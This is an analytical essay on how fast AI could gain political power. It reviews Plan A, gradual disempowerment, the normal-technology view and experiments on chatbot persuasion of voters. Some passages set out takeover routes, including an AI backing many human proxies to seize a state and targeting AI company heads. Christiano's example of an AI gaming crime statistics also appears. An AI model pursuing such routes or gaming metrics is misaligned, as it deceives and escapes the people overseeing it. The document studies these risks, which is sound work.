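Governments would have little time, because in the plan superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if they did nothing. A President elected in November 2028 would take office in January 2029, and even if China agreed that spring, the monitoring might not be ready until 2030 or 2031. Engineers would have to start work on the monitoring before the politicians agreed, or both countries would have to switch off most of their chips while they waited, as they do in the scenario with competing AIs. Switching off the chips is the more certain option, but it would be very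 expensive and would hurt voters and companies at once.

After the deal, the plan slows down. Existing companies train better models in the early 2030s under a limit that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at AIs about as capable as the most brilliant humans, which then work on making superintelligence safe. Around 2040, once researchers are very sure their AIs are aligned, governments give those AIs the final say over a few matters such as nuclear weapons, while people still decide ordinary policy.

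An AI waits about five years between matching the best human minds and receiving formal authority. This wait is a safety measure and would be extended if the research took longer. It isn't an estimate of how long officials would need to trust an AI.

They can't lengthen it indefinitely, because they expect the agreement to weaken. Alexander points out that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, although the START arms treaties did much better. China might also be training a dangerous AI on hidden chips, and the team calculate that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage this way. Tom Davidson raised a further problem, according to *Additional research for Plan A*, which the team published the day after the plan. The plan lets countries build vast amounts of computing power that they can't use for the riskiest research under its rules. If the deal collapsed,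 they could very quickly redirect that computing power to such research, leaving governments even less time to respond than they have now.

Domestic politics is the fastest-moving part of Plan A. To make up for lost jobs, the US starts paying every citizen a dividend in 2033, worth $25,000 a year at first and $1.6 million by 2035. Alexander acknowledges that readers may wonder where the political will comes from. Plan A answers that trustworthy AI forecasters would show voters and politicians what each policy would lead to. This assumes that people would accept forecasts that went against their party or their income.

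| Scenario | US–China agreement | How far AI has progressed | What leads to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, race ending | 2029 | More than a year after superintelligence | AIs that both governments trust arrange it |
| AI 2027, slowdown ending | July 2028 | About three months after superintelligence | AIs draft it, seven months after human diplomats fail |
| Competing AIs | December 2027 | About three months after the first superhuman AI researcher | A drone strike, nuclear threats and a bargain between AIs |
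| *Situational Awareness* | No date | After the US has a clear lead | An American offer to share the benefits |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Late 2020s | Plan begins about a year before AI can do all of an AI company's coding | Frightening advances and a willing President |

In the three forecasts that give a date, superhuman AIs negotiate the agreement. Under Plan A, human diplomats would have to reach a comparable one before they have such help. Its timetable therefore depends much less on officials trusting AI and much more on the speed of ordinary diplomacy.

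### Would politicians see it the same way?

A reader who admired Plan A objected to its politics in a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement. The plan seems to assume that by 2028 American leaders will believe there is a race to superintelligence and that AI policy can't be separated from China policy. The reader argued that most politicians see these as two different issues and that superintelligence sounds absurd to them. Even if voters were furious about AI, a promise to take over the AI companies would be simpler for a candidate to make than a promise of a treaty with China. The Defense Production Act might provide the legal authority, and the country has shown with Prohibition that it is capable of drastic measures.

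This objection is serious because it holds even if politicians pay attention to AI. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue of the 2028 election, though he notes that it wasn't on Gallup's latest list of voters' main concerns. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, he says AI is already deeply unpopular. If he is right, candidates will have to promise something, but they could promise nationalisation, a ban on new data centres or help for people who lose their jobs, none of which needs China's agreement. Expecting rapid progress doesn't necessarily lead to support for such an agreement either. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and concludes that America should stay ahead.

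In the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, someone who helped write the plan concedes that it "probably won't happen regardless of the timeline", since it depends on the US government deciding to change course. He would still pitch it to the Trump administration and its successor. He thinks its chances will improve as AI has larger effects and creates more political will for unprecedented steps. The team also list American domestic governance among the parts of the plan they are especially unsure about. Alexander defends the plan with an idea from the economist Milton Friedman, that governments change course during crises and then adopt whatever plan is available.

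Planning for a crisis that may never come is reasonable, but Plan A also needs the crisis to come early enough. The plan would preferably begin about a year before AI can do all the coding at an AI company, since starting later would make secret projects much more dangerous. At that point, AI may not yet have frightened enough voters. In its own notes on the AI 2027 tabletop exercises, the AI Futures Project thought major government intervention unlikely before someone had built an automated research engineer. If that forecast is right, the political will for Plan A would probably arrive after the plan's preferred starting date.

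Some critics of the plan on LessWrong wanted governments to do even more. One, who had worked on the plan for months, preferred restricting the supply of computing power, which he thought could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Another wanted to stop researchers from publishing new methods. Kokotajlo told the second commenter that he was open to a harsher version if the political will for it appeared.

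## Accounts in which influence takes years or decades

In Plan A, politicians get a decade to prepare because two governments slow AI down. Some writers expect AI to take years or decades to gain political influence even if nobody slows it down. They fall into two camps that otherwise agree on little. One expects people to lose power gradually, without anyone seizing it, and considers this no less dangerous than a coup. The other expects AI to spread slowly enough for people to stay in charge of it.

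### What a state needs its people for

Governments treat their citizens fairly well partly because voters can remove them and partly because they need their citizens' help. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the need for help may matter more. States have always relied on people to work, pay taxes, serve in the army and obey most laws voluntarily. A government that wants skilled workers and willing soldiers has to offer them something in return, and the paper credits this with much of the spread of public schooling and political rights.

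AI could reduce governments' reliance on their citizens. If AI systems do most of the work, the government will collect much of its revenue from the profits they generate and have less to gain from a healthy, educated population. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and rulers who mistreat the population they recruit from risk a coup, but autonomous weapons and automated surveillance weaken both limits. AI may also draft and interpret laws, which could grow too complicated for people to use without an AI's help.

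Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with today's rentier states, which are funded mainly by income such as oil revenue. Such a state needs little tax from its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them, and it can pay the elite and the army to stay loyal.

Unlike the coup scenarios of Davidson and colleagues, *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't require a leader who wants obedient machines in place of people. A minister might automate a benefits office to save money, and a general might buy drones because a neighbouring country has them. An autocrat might prefer AI officials because they don't take bribes or build up a following. Each decision can be sensible, and anyone who refuses risks falling behind.

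Replacing lost wages with state support could make things worse, because people would depend on a state that no longer depends on them. That would give the state leverage over the voters who are supposed to control it. The citizens' dividend in Plan A would create this kind of dependence.

In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the country is rich, crime is low and elections continue. Politicians still pass laws, but they ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing ones mean. On the five-level scale, this is routine deference, with humans still holding most formal authority. In the worse outcome, the state treats people as a nuisance or a security risk, and they may struggle to get food and housing.

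### "Gradual" could mean ten years

Kulveit and colleagues give no dates themselves, but they quote a 2024 forecast by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who saw a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that led to extinction. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the 2040s. A "gradual" loss of power therefore has no decisive moment, but on Critch's dates it could be complete after three US presidential elections.

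The historical examples in the paper mostly suggest a slower pace. In South Korea and Taiwan, investment in education helped bring about democracy, but only after two generations. The English landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution, which the paper cites as a warning that owning capital may not protect people. The aristocracy's decline also shows how slowly formal power can follow economic power, since the House of Lords could block legislation outright until 1911, about 140 years after the first water-powered cotton mills. Ordinary voters might likewise keep their rights long after the economy has stopped depending on them.

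Norway is a partial test of the rentier argument. It was already a democracy when an oil company made the first big find in its waters in 1969, and it has remained one through half a century of oil money. But Norway still needs its workers and taxpayers, so its example only shows that democracy can survive when a state becomes somewhat less dependent on its people.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual accounts, including this one, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. The criticism is fair, because people who lost their jobs to AI could still vote for some years and might elect a government that restricted it. But Kulveit and colleagues think that AI could make it harder for people to organise, and that companies would spend their growing profits on shaping policy and public opinion. Whether voters act in time depends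 partly on how quickly jobs disappear. If most jobs went within three years, voters would have little time to respond, but they would almost certainly notice what was happening.

The scenario in Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* also starts slowly but could end abruptly. In a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he argues that machine learning will make us better at getting "what we can measure", which could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe". For example, a mayor who wants less crime might tell an AI to reduce reported crimes. The AI could do this by making crimes harder to report, and the figures would look excellent for years.

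Christiano also worries that training could produce "greedy" patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence. These might come to dominate a system and then cause a sudden breakdown. In his scenario, people might therefore spend many years becoming dependent on systems they can't correct, then lose control of them in a few days. Anyone watching for a slow decline in human control could miss the sudden loss.

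It is hard to say when either process becomes irreversible. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that handing decisions to AI doesn't by itself permanently disempower people, because they may still have the right to overrule the AI, something to replace it with and institutions that can change the arrangement. For example, a finance ministry that has followed an AI's budget advice for ten years can still go back to human economists if it has kept some. If it dismissed them all in the third year, the change may have become irreversible then, without anyone noticing.

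### From a working model to a changed ministry

The second camp's main statement is the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large effects to take decades. They call this their median outcome and don't attach probabilities to it. Their "normal" technologies include ones with large effects, such as electricity and the internet.

They distinguish between the invention of an AI method, its development into a useful product, and the diffusion of that product through society. Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption by individuals and the later adaptation of organisations, laws and norms. The table gives his example of each stage alongside a hypothetical one from a tax office.

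| Stage | Narayanan's example | In a tax office |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | A model can find errors in tax returns |
| Product | An AI code editor | A company sells a secure version that works with the office's records |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Some auditors use it on routine cases |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | The office reorganises its teams, and a new law allows automatic decisions |

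Each stage has its own speed limits. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric ones. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their factories around electric motors. Adaptation can also stall. In a guide to their essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the harm the delay causes.

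Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that what matters is an AI's power, not its intelligence. Many of the limits on that power lie outside the AI, which can't give itself a vote in Parliament or access to a classified network by improving its own design. Bostrom also thought that human organisations would change slowly, but he concluded that a superintelligence would go around them. Narayanan and Kapoor want people to make that difficult, and they describe their view as "as much a prescription as a prediction". This makes their slow timetable less secure, because it depends partly on officials keeping limits in place when removing them would save money.

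Some of their evidence shows that people can have access to AI without using it for anything important. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users tried one on any given day. The share of American doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

But the first example also shows how quickly such a barrier can disappear. According to the same guide, use of thinking models rose dramatically after the release of GPT-5, which chose the model automatically, so users didn't need to learn anything new.

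A larger problem for the slow view, at least in politics, is that an AI can influence a government without spreading through the whole economy. Agent-5, in AI 2027, needs only a few hundred people in Washington. A president could start asking an AI for advice immediately, without reorganising any department, and if she came to trust it, her early use of it would matter more than the habits of a million doctors. The case for slow influence is much stronger for formal authority than for routine deference.

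AI Futures Project disputes the claim that AI will spread slowly. In its reply to the essay, it attributes to Narayanan and Kapoor the view that people will be so concerned about safety that they may wait decades before using AI. The record partly shows how cautious officials have been, and a later section examines it.

### Two slow futures, one of them frightening

Kulveit and colleagues could accept almost everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about speed and still argue that a state that takes thirty years to automate itself ends up not needing its citizens. The two groups disagree about whether people keep control during those years.

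Narayanan and Kapoor expect people's jobs to consist more and more of controlling AI. They don't think control will be especially hard, even if nobody learns to give AI systems exactly the right goals. Kulveit and colleagues reply, in effect, that controlling individual systems would leave most of the problem unsolved, because each AI could do what its owner asked while society as a whole drifted away from what people wanted.

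A company run on AI advice illustrates the disagreement. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives leaving most or all big decisions to AI. Readers might disagree about whether such a chief executive is in charge of a very good tool or only formally approves what the AI decides. The answer depends on whether she could still reject the advice and keep her job. She probably couldn't if every competitor followed its AI and the shareholders knew it.

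### What the rival camps agreed on

In their joint essay for Asterisk, Narayanan, Kapoor and three members of the AI 2027 team used "strong AGI" to mean AI that learns, adapts, works alone and coordinates at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything they can, faster and more cheaply. Both sides agreed that until strong AGI exists, AI would be a normal technology. It would work mainly as a tool, and industries would hand over tasks one at a time as they came to trust it. They also agreed that strong AGI wouldn't be normal at all if someone developed and deployed it within the next decade.

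In November 2025, all five expected the world of early 2029 to look basically the same as it did at the time, though the AI 2027 members agreed "only barely". In the AI 2027 scenario, American officials are accepting almost all of Agent-5's recommendations by mid-2028.

The AI 2027 team expected AI companies to reach strong AGI by continuing much as they were, with progress speeding up sharply once AI automated AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that anyone could build it in a laboratory. They thought an AI would need long experience of the real world to become that capable, which would limit the pace of progress. They expected humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

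The two sides also differed on giving AI control of government decisions. Both opposed doing so now, but the AI 2027 members thought it might make sense later for systems that researchers had rigorously shown to be safe.

Much of the dispute between the "months" and "decades" accounts is about when an AI like Agent-5 will arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone will have one soon, and they don't estimate how long a Cabinet would take to trust it. They say that their framework would have failed if strong AGI were deployed within the decade. The word "deployed" leaves some room for a slower outcome, because a company could build strong AGI in 2030 and still wait three years for a government to use it.

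### A market in which everyone adapts

Some sceptics doubt that even a very capable AI could gain power quickly, because so many people already compete for it. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post on LessWrong, sets out this argument before rejecting it. In an efficient financial market, an easy way to make money soon stops working because other traders copy it or bet against it. Power may work the same way. If an AI finds a new way to win over voters, its opponents will study the method, copy it or warn people about it. Unlike a computer system, which can be broken into suddenly, a society notices that something strange is happening and pushes back.

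It is also unclear how much political talent matters. Great politicians usually rise to power once or twice, in one country and one set of circumstances, so we can't easily tell their skill from their luck. Even for trained salespeople, finding the right customers and making many attempts may matter more than being exceptionally persuasive. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a much better player wins almost every time. Chance plays a larger role in politics, and the other players can change sides. If skill matters less in politics, an AI far beyond human ability might gain only a modest advantage.

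Lyndon Johnson is often the first counterexample. He dominated the US Senate in the 1950s and pushed major civil rights laws through Congress as president in the 1960s. As vice president in between, he had very little influence, though he was presumably no less talented. His career suggests that extraordinary political skill exists but needs the right office to produce influence.

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. (The next section covers experiments relevant to this prediction.) They also think human ability depends more on tools than on biology, so people resisting an AI's persuasion could use AI to improve their defences.

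However, the market argument depends on competition. In the race ending of AI 2027, Agent-5 is closer to a monopoly, since nearly everyone who matters takes its advice and an opponent who wants to understand its tactics would have to ask Agent-5 itself. The argument also depends on people adapting faster than the AI changes its methods. If a legislature takes two years to ban a campaign technique that an AI replaces every month, the AI will stay well ahead.

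### If a dictator could do it

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* replies to sceptics that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon each took over a state. It argues that a superintelligence should therefore be able to help someone else do the same, by choosing human proxies and advising them. Such dictators faced some constraints, but Stalin could still order a country to build an atomic bomb, and an AI would need roughly that much power to get its own infrastructure built.

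The post argues that luck was only part of the explanation, since Lenin and Hitler both wrote about their plans years before they carried them out. An AI could also wait for a crisis, and might not have to wait long if AI was causing mass unemployment. It could support many potential dictators at first and then concentrate on those who made progress.

The last idea is the strongest because an AI with many proxies is likely to succeed much sooner than an AI with one. Suppose each proxy has a 2% chance of taking power in a given year. A single proxy will probably wait decades. With 50 proxies whose chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds within the year is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. In reality their chances wouldn't be independent, since several might compete for the same office and one proxy's exposure would make people suspicious of the others. The benefit would still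 be large, and it doesn't require the AI to be much more persuasive than a good human adviser.

The dictators are weaker evidence of speed. Lenin published *What Is to Be Done?* in 1902 and took power in 1917. Hitler published the first volume of *Mein Kampf* in 1925 and became chancellor in 1933. The post's author even writes that an AI could "spend years failing until opportunity strikes", which supports the claim that it could eventually succeed, but not that it would succeed quickly. The author uses the dictators only to show that at least one route to power exists, and expects a superintelligence to have much faster ones.

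The post also points to "AI psychosis", in which people damage their own lives under the influence of a chatbot. This shows that current AI can strongly influence some people. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention it as an effect that surprised most observers. But an AI that can captivate vulnerable people may still fail to persuade the particular minister whose approval it needs. The post suggests starting with the heads of AI companies, who are inclined to think well of their own creations and whose products reach almost a billion people. That seems the most plausible shortcut, since it requires winning over very few people and no voters.

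One commenter described seeking power over others as a zero-sum game. If AI made everyone more persuasive, more people would compete for power, and it might become more evenly spread. This is plausible if the best systems are widely available, but much less so if one company keeps its best model to itself.

### One process in two stages?

After the joint essay, the slow and fast views can be read as two stages of one story, in which AI spreads gradually until strong AGI arrives and then gains power within months. The AI 2027 members lean toward this reading, though they think AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI. Several things would have to be true for this reading to hold.

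For political influence to grow quickly at any stage, strong AGI would have to arrive fairly suddenly, from a laboratory. If it instead developed through decades of real-world use, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect of any gradual route, officials and laws could change alongside it, and there might be no fast stage.

Influence gained in the slow stage would also have to carry over to the new system. A ministry might spend six years getting an AI approved, connected to its files and accepted by its staff, only for the supplier to replace the model with a far more capable one in the seventh. The ministry would need no new contract or training, and its officials would already ask the AI about everything, so they might go from relying on it to routinely deferring to it in six months. The jump in the use of thinking models after GPT-5 is a small example of an upgrade taking effect this fast. The ministry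 could prevent such a rapid shift by approving every new model separately, as medicines regulators do with new drugs, but then much of the previous six years' progress would not carry over.

Finally, people would have to lack strong defences at the end of the slow stage. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend using that time to make institutions more resilient. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the state will meanwhile become less dependent on its citizens and less willing to protect them. If they are right, a strong AI would have much less left to do to gain political power.

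Narayanan and Kapoor warn in *AI as Normal Technology* that mixing their view with *AI 2027* risks an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". The warning applies to two-stage accounts, in which AI gains influence slowly at first and then quickly. These accounts need outside limits that hold back weaker AI but give way to stronger AI, which the *AI 2027* team believes and Narayanan and Kapoor deny. They are therefore versions of *AI 2027* with a longer early stage. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's effects could be gradual at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. That is true, but a gradual start is not evidence that a fast stage will follow.

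If one does follow, how fast it seems will depend on when the count starts. In the ministry, AI won routine deference six and a half years after the first application for approval, but only six months after the new model arrived.

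## Whether AI persuasion moves voters far enough and fast enough

The AI in that ministry has to win over only a few dozen officials, while the Omegas in *Life 3.0* and the head of state in the coup report who hopes for landslides need to win over whole electorates. How long that would take depends first on how far an AI can shift public opinion and how long the shift lasts.

*Artificial Influence* (2023) gave an early argument that AI might change mass opinion quickly. New opinions usually spread from person to person, but an AI could talk to millions of people directly. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, expects the effect on elections to stay limited because people hold their political views firmly, distrust political messages and have limited attention. Experiments now allow a rough check on both views.

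### Nine minutes with a chatbot

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 AI models, and rated it again. The AI argued for a fixed side of one of 707 issues, and the average conversation lasted nine minutes. People who talked to the strongest models moved about 9 to 12 points further towards the AI's side than a control group did.

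These points are averages on a scale of agreement. Someone who goes from 20 to 30 has moved ten points and still disagrees.

Arguments built on facts, or on claims that looked like facts, worked best. Models told to use plenty of evidence moved people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, which makes fast persuasion a little more plausible, since an AI wouldn't need to gather data on every voter first. The researchers estimated that a model with all the best settings would move people by about 16 points, or 26 among those who initially disagreed, and that nearly 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate.

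Opinions about candidates are harder to change. In *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues described experiments around real elections. Vargiu and Nai's commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) reported that more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reported that Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to ten points. David Rand, a senior author, said about one in 25 people in the US and one in ten in the other two countries reported a change in voting intention, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*.

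Rand told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from video ads. The largest shift, in a test with about 500 people, was on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. This fits the other results, since Americans had spent nine years forming opinions about Trump by 2024, while few had probably thought much about psychedelics policy.

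Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might not carry over to real politics.

### Against debaters and canvassers

An AI that moves people by ten points is a new danger only if human campaigners can't do the same. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares AI models with talented human persuaders. 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

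| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best 87 from a tournament of 1,154 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the human persuaders had a higher estimated effect than the AI's average, even though the debaters had several advantages. They chose the issues, had three weeks' notice, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for a £1,000 prize. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

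Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. A debater took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. The AI only tied with the coached debaters when it was limited to human speed and length. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People couldn't tell which partners had made things up.

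The result applies to typed conversation, where a fast writer has an obvious advantage. The canvassers presumably work mostly face to face. A friend or a family doctor might also be more persuasive than any stranger.

Two American studies suggest that chatbots are becoming more persuasive relative to campaign videos. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models were about as persuasive as videos from real campaigns. In August 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le repeated the comparison with newer models for *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). Support for giving illegal immigrants cheaper college tuition rose by 20 percentage points after a conversation with an AI and by 13.5 after a short campaign video. But the newer chatbots wrote over twice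 as many words per conversation as the earlier ones, so part of the gain may come from length.

The two American studies and the debate experiments count against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion without refuting it. AI is now better than trained humans at changing opinions by text, but the prediction was about getting people to act against their own interests, and people can change their minds about college tuition without doing that. Altman's forecast that superhuman persuasion would come before superhuman general intelligence looks more plausible than it did in 2023, at least for text.

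Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither conversation nor tailoring was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. In the *Levers* experiments, by contrast, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message. The *Levers* result probably deserves more weight because its sample was large enough to detect a modest difference that smaller studies could miss. Both studies found that tailoring had little effect on persuasion.

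### How quickly the effect fades

In several of these studies, the researchers went back to their participants later.

| Study | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| *Levers*, British policy issues | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues, US presidential election | One month | About a third |
| Chen and colleagues (2025), immigration | Five weeks | 57% |
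| Debate experiments, British policy issues | Five to ten months | 14% |

The last row comes from September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 people from the debate experiments. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Ten minutes of typing still had some effect after most of a year, which is impressive, but 1.9 points on a scale of agreement is very little for someone who wants to win an election. So a persuader has to reach people in the last weeks before the vote or keep talking to them until then.

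### From opinion to action

An AI could also try to get people who already agree with it to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested this in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), using real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Across two studies with 14,779 British adults, a conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. Signing meant giving a real name and email address on a separate website.

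The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Providing lots of information was among the best methods for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16 points. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, and it increased signing mainly among people who already supported it.

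The debate team found a similar pattern in charitable donations. They gave people a £1 bonus and a conversation about Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on donations.

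Getting supporters to the polls may therefore be a better use of AI than converting opponents, and it could be enough to swing a close election. But people signed the petition on the same device minutes after the conversation, whereas most voters have to leave the house and vote days later. A petition can also collect signatures from any number of mild sympathisers, while many of a party's supporters would have voted anyway.

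### A baseline of zero

None of these experiments measured how people voted, though there is good evidence from real elections on campaigns run by humans. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments with nine of their own. Their best estimate of the effect of letters, phone calls and doorstep visits on which candidate Americans choose in a general election is zero. They guess that television and online advertising also have no effect, but they have less evidence for this.

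The experimenters randomly chose which voters to contact, and a rival campaign wouldn't have known which voters to answer, so the two parties' campaigns canceling each other out can't explain the result. Kalla and Broockman think that by election day voters have heard all the arguments they care to remember, and that most of them decide by party label.

When campaigns contacted voters months before an election and measured the effect immediately, they sometimes found one. But it faded before election day, and the same methods usually failed when campaigns used them closer to the vote. An AI would face the same problem, because most of the effect of talking to voters early would be gone by the time they voted, and voters it reached later would already have made up their minds.

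Campaigns could, however, change votes in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters can't rely on a party label. In a summary of the research, Kalla and Broockman also described an organisation that ran experiments early in the campaign to find which voters it could persuade, which gained it an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in one state. An AI that could run thousands of such experiments every week might find persuadable voters much faster. It would also do well to start with primaries, which often have low turnout and, in safe seats, effectively decide who goes to Congress.

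Survey experiments can greatly overstate how much a campaign message would change votes, so a 20-point effect in a survey should not be read as 20 points at the polls. In Chen and colleagues' survey experiments, a short campaign video moved opinion on a policy by 13.5 percentage points. In real general elections, the best guess for the effect of advertising on which candidate people choose is about zero. Part of the gap is because changing a vote is harder than changing an opinion on a policy such as tuition fees.

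### Getting people to talk

In every experiment, the researchers paid people to take part. Long conversations full of information are the most persuasive, but it is unclear how many people would choose to have one with an AI about politics. *Levers* suggests this may be the most important limit on AI persuasion.

Participants in the *Levers* experiments could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average, so they probably didn't find the conversations very tedious. However, they had signed up for a survey, while a campaign has to interrupt people who haven't agreed to take part in anything.

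In 2025 Chen and colleagues estimated that AI would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting the voter's attention, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. But campaigns could expand the ordinary methods much more easily, because a party can buy another million television views tomorrow and has no comparable way to buy a million ten-minute conversations.

Campaigns reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters, so better evidence may come soon.

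### From a conversation to a vote

A simple multiplication shows how much depends on reach:

change in vote share = share of voters reached × share of those who engage × immediate effect × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose a party invites half the electorate to chat with its AI, and 5% of those invited have a proper conversation. Both figures are invented. For the immediate effect, we can use four percentage points, based on the one American in 25 who reported a change in voting intention. This generously counts every change as a gain for the party. If the conversations take place a month before the election, about a third of the effect will last. The result is 0.5 × 0.05 × 4 × ⅓, or about 0.03 percentage points, which is about 50,000 of 150 million voters. That could decide an almost tied state but would make no difference in most elections.

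Suppose 60% of voters already use the same AI assistant every day, half of them discuss politics with it, and the company that makes it decides to favour one candidate. The company doesn't need to recruit anyone, and it can renew the effect right up to the election. If we therefore assume that the full four-point effect lasts, the candidate gains 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2 points, which widens the margin by 2.4 points if the votes come from the opponent. A shift of that size towards the loser, spread evenly across the states, would have changed the winner of each of the last three US presidential elections.

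| | A party's chatbot | One daily assistant | Two rival assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters reached | 50% | 60% | 36% and 24% |
| Share of those who engage | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Immediate effect | 4 points | 4 points | 4 points in opposite directions |
| Share that lasts | One third | All | All |
| Change in vote share | 0.03 points | 1.2 points | 0.24 points |

The persuasion in the first two columns is equally strong. The figure in the second column is 36 times as large only because the assistant reaches more people and can talk to them again. Persuasion through an assistant is also fast, since a company can update its model for all users in a day.

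The four-point estimate could easily be too high or too low. If Kalla and Broockman's estimate of zero effect also holds for AI, every result in the table is zero. The *Nature* experiments also used an AI that argued openly for a candidate. Newspapers would report on a popular assistant that did this within hours, and an assistant that only slanted its answers might have a smaller effect.

Repetition might make the effect larger. If each conversation adds four points and a third of that survives each month, someone who has one conversation a month will eventually move about six points (4 + 4/3 + 4/9 and so on). With weekly conversations and the same rate of fading, the total approaches 17 points. This assumes that the twentieth conversation works as well as the first, which seems unlikely. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations among the questions for future research,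 and it is probably the most important of them for a public that talks to AI daily.

### When both sides have the same AI

In the table's last column, two assistants support opposing candidates, and 60% of their users use the more popular one. Most of the effect cancels out, and the more popular assistant's candidate gains 0.24 points. With equal numbers of users, neither candidate would gain. In practice, people might choose the assistant that shares their politics, and each assistant would then mostly encourage people who already support its candidate to vote.

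The danger remains even with equal access if both campaigns rent their AI from the same company. Hackenburg and colleagues point out in the debate study that the company could decide which views its models will argue for. That would put the chief executive in Kastner's story in a very strong position.

Cheap persuasion might not produce landslides. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) analyses a ruling group that needs majority support for each policy and can pay to change people's minds. In the simplest case, the group will make up a shortfall in support if doing so costs no more than the policy is worth to it. It stops at 50%, because further support costs money and brings no benefit. It also prefers to keep opinion near an even split, so that it can cheaply shift the majority if it later wants a different policy. But when two opposed groups alternate in power, each has a reason to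 push opinion further, to where the other can't easily win it back.

This mathematical model assumes that persuasion works at some price, so it isn't evidence that AI can persuade voters. But it suggests that people watching for huge majorities like the Omegas' might miss a government that narrowly won every important vote.

### Which scenarios the evidence supports

The experiments fit the stories in which a persuader already has an audience. They suggest that the Omegas were right to build trusted channels before trying to change anyone's politics. Persuasion alone probably wouldn't produce their landslides, but Tegmark doesn't rely on it alone. Kastner's chief executive only needs to help a political ally win in 2028. A shift of a point or so from social media might be enough in a close race, but not if the ally were ten points behind.

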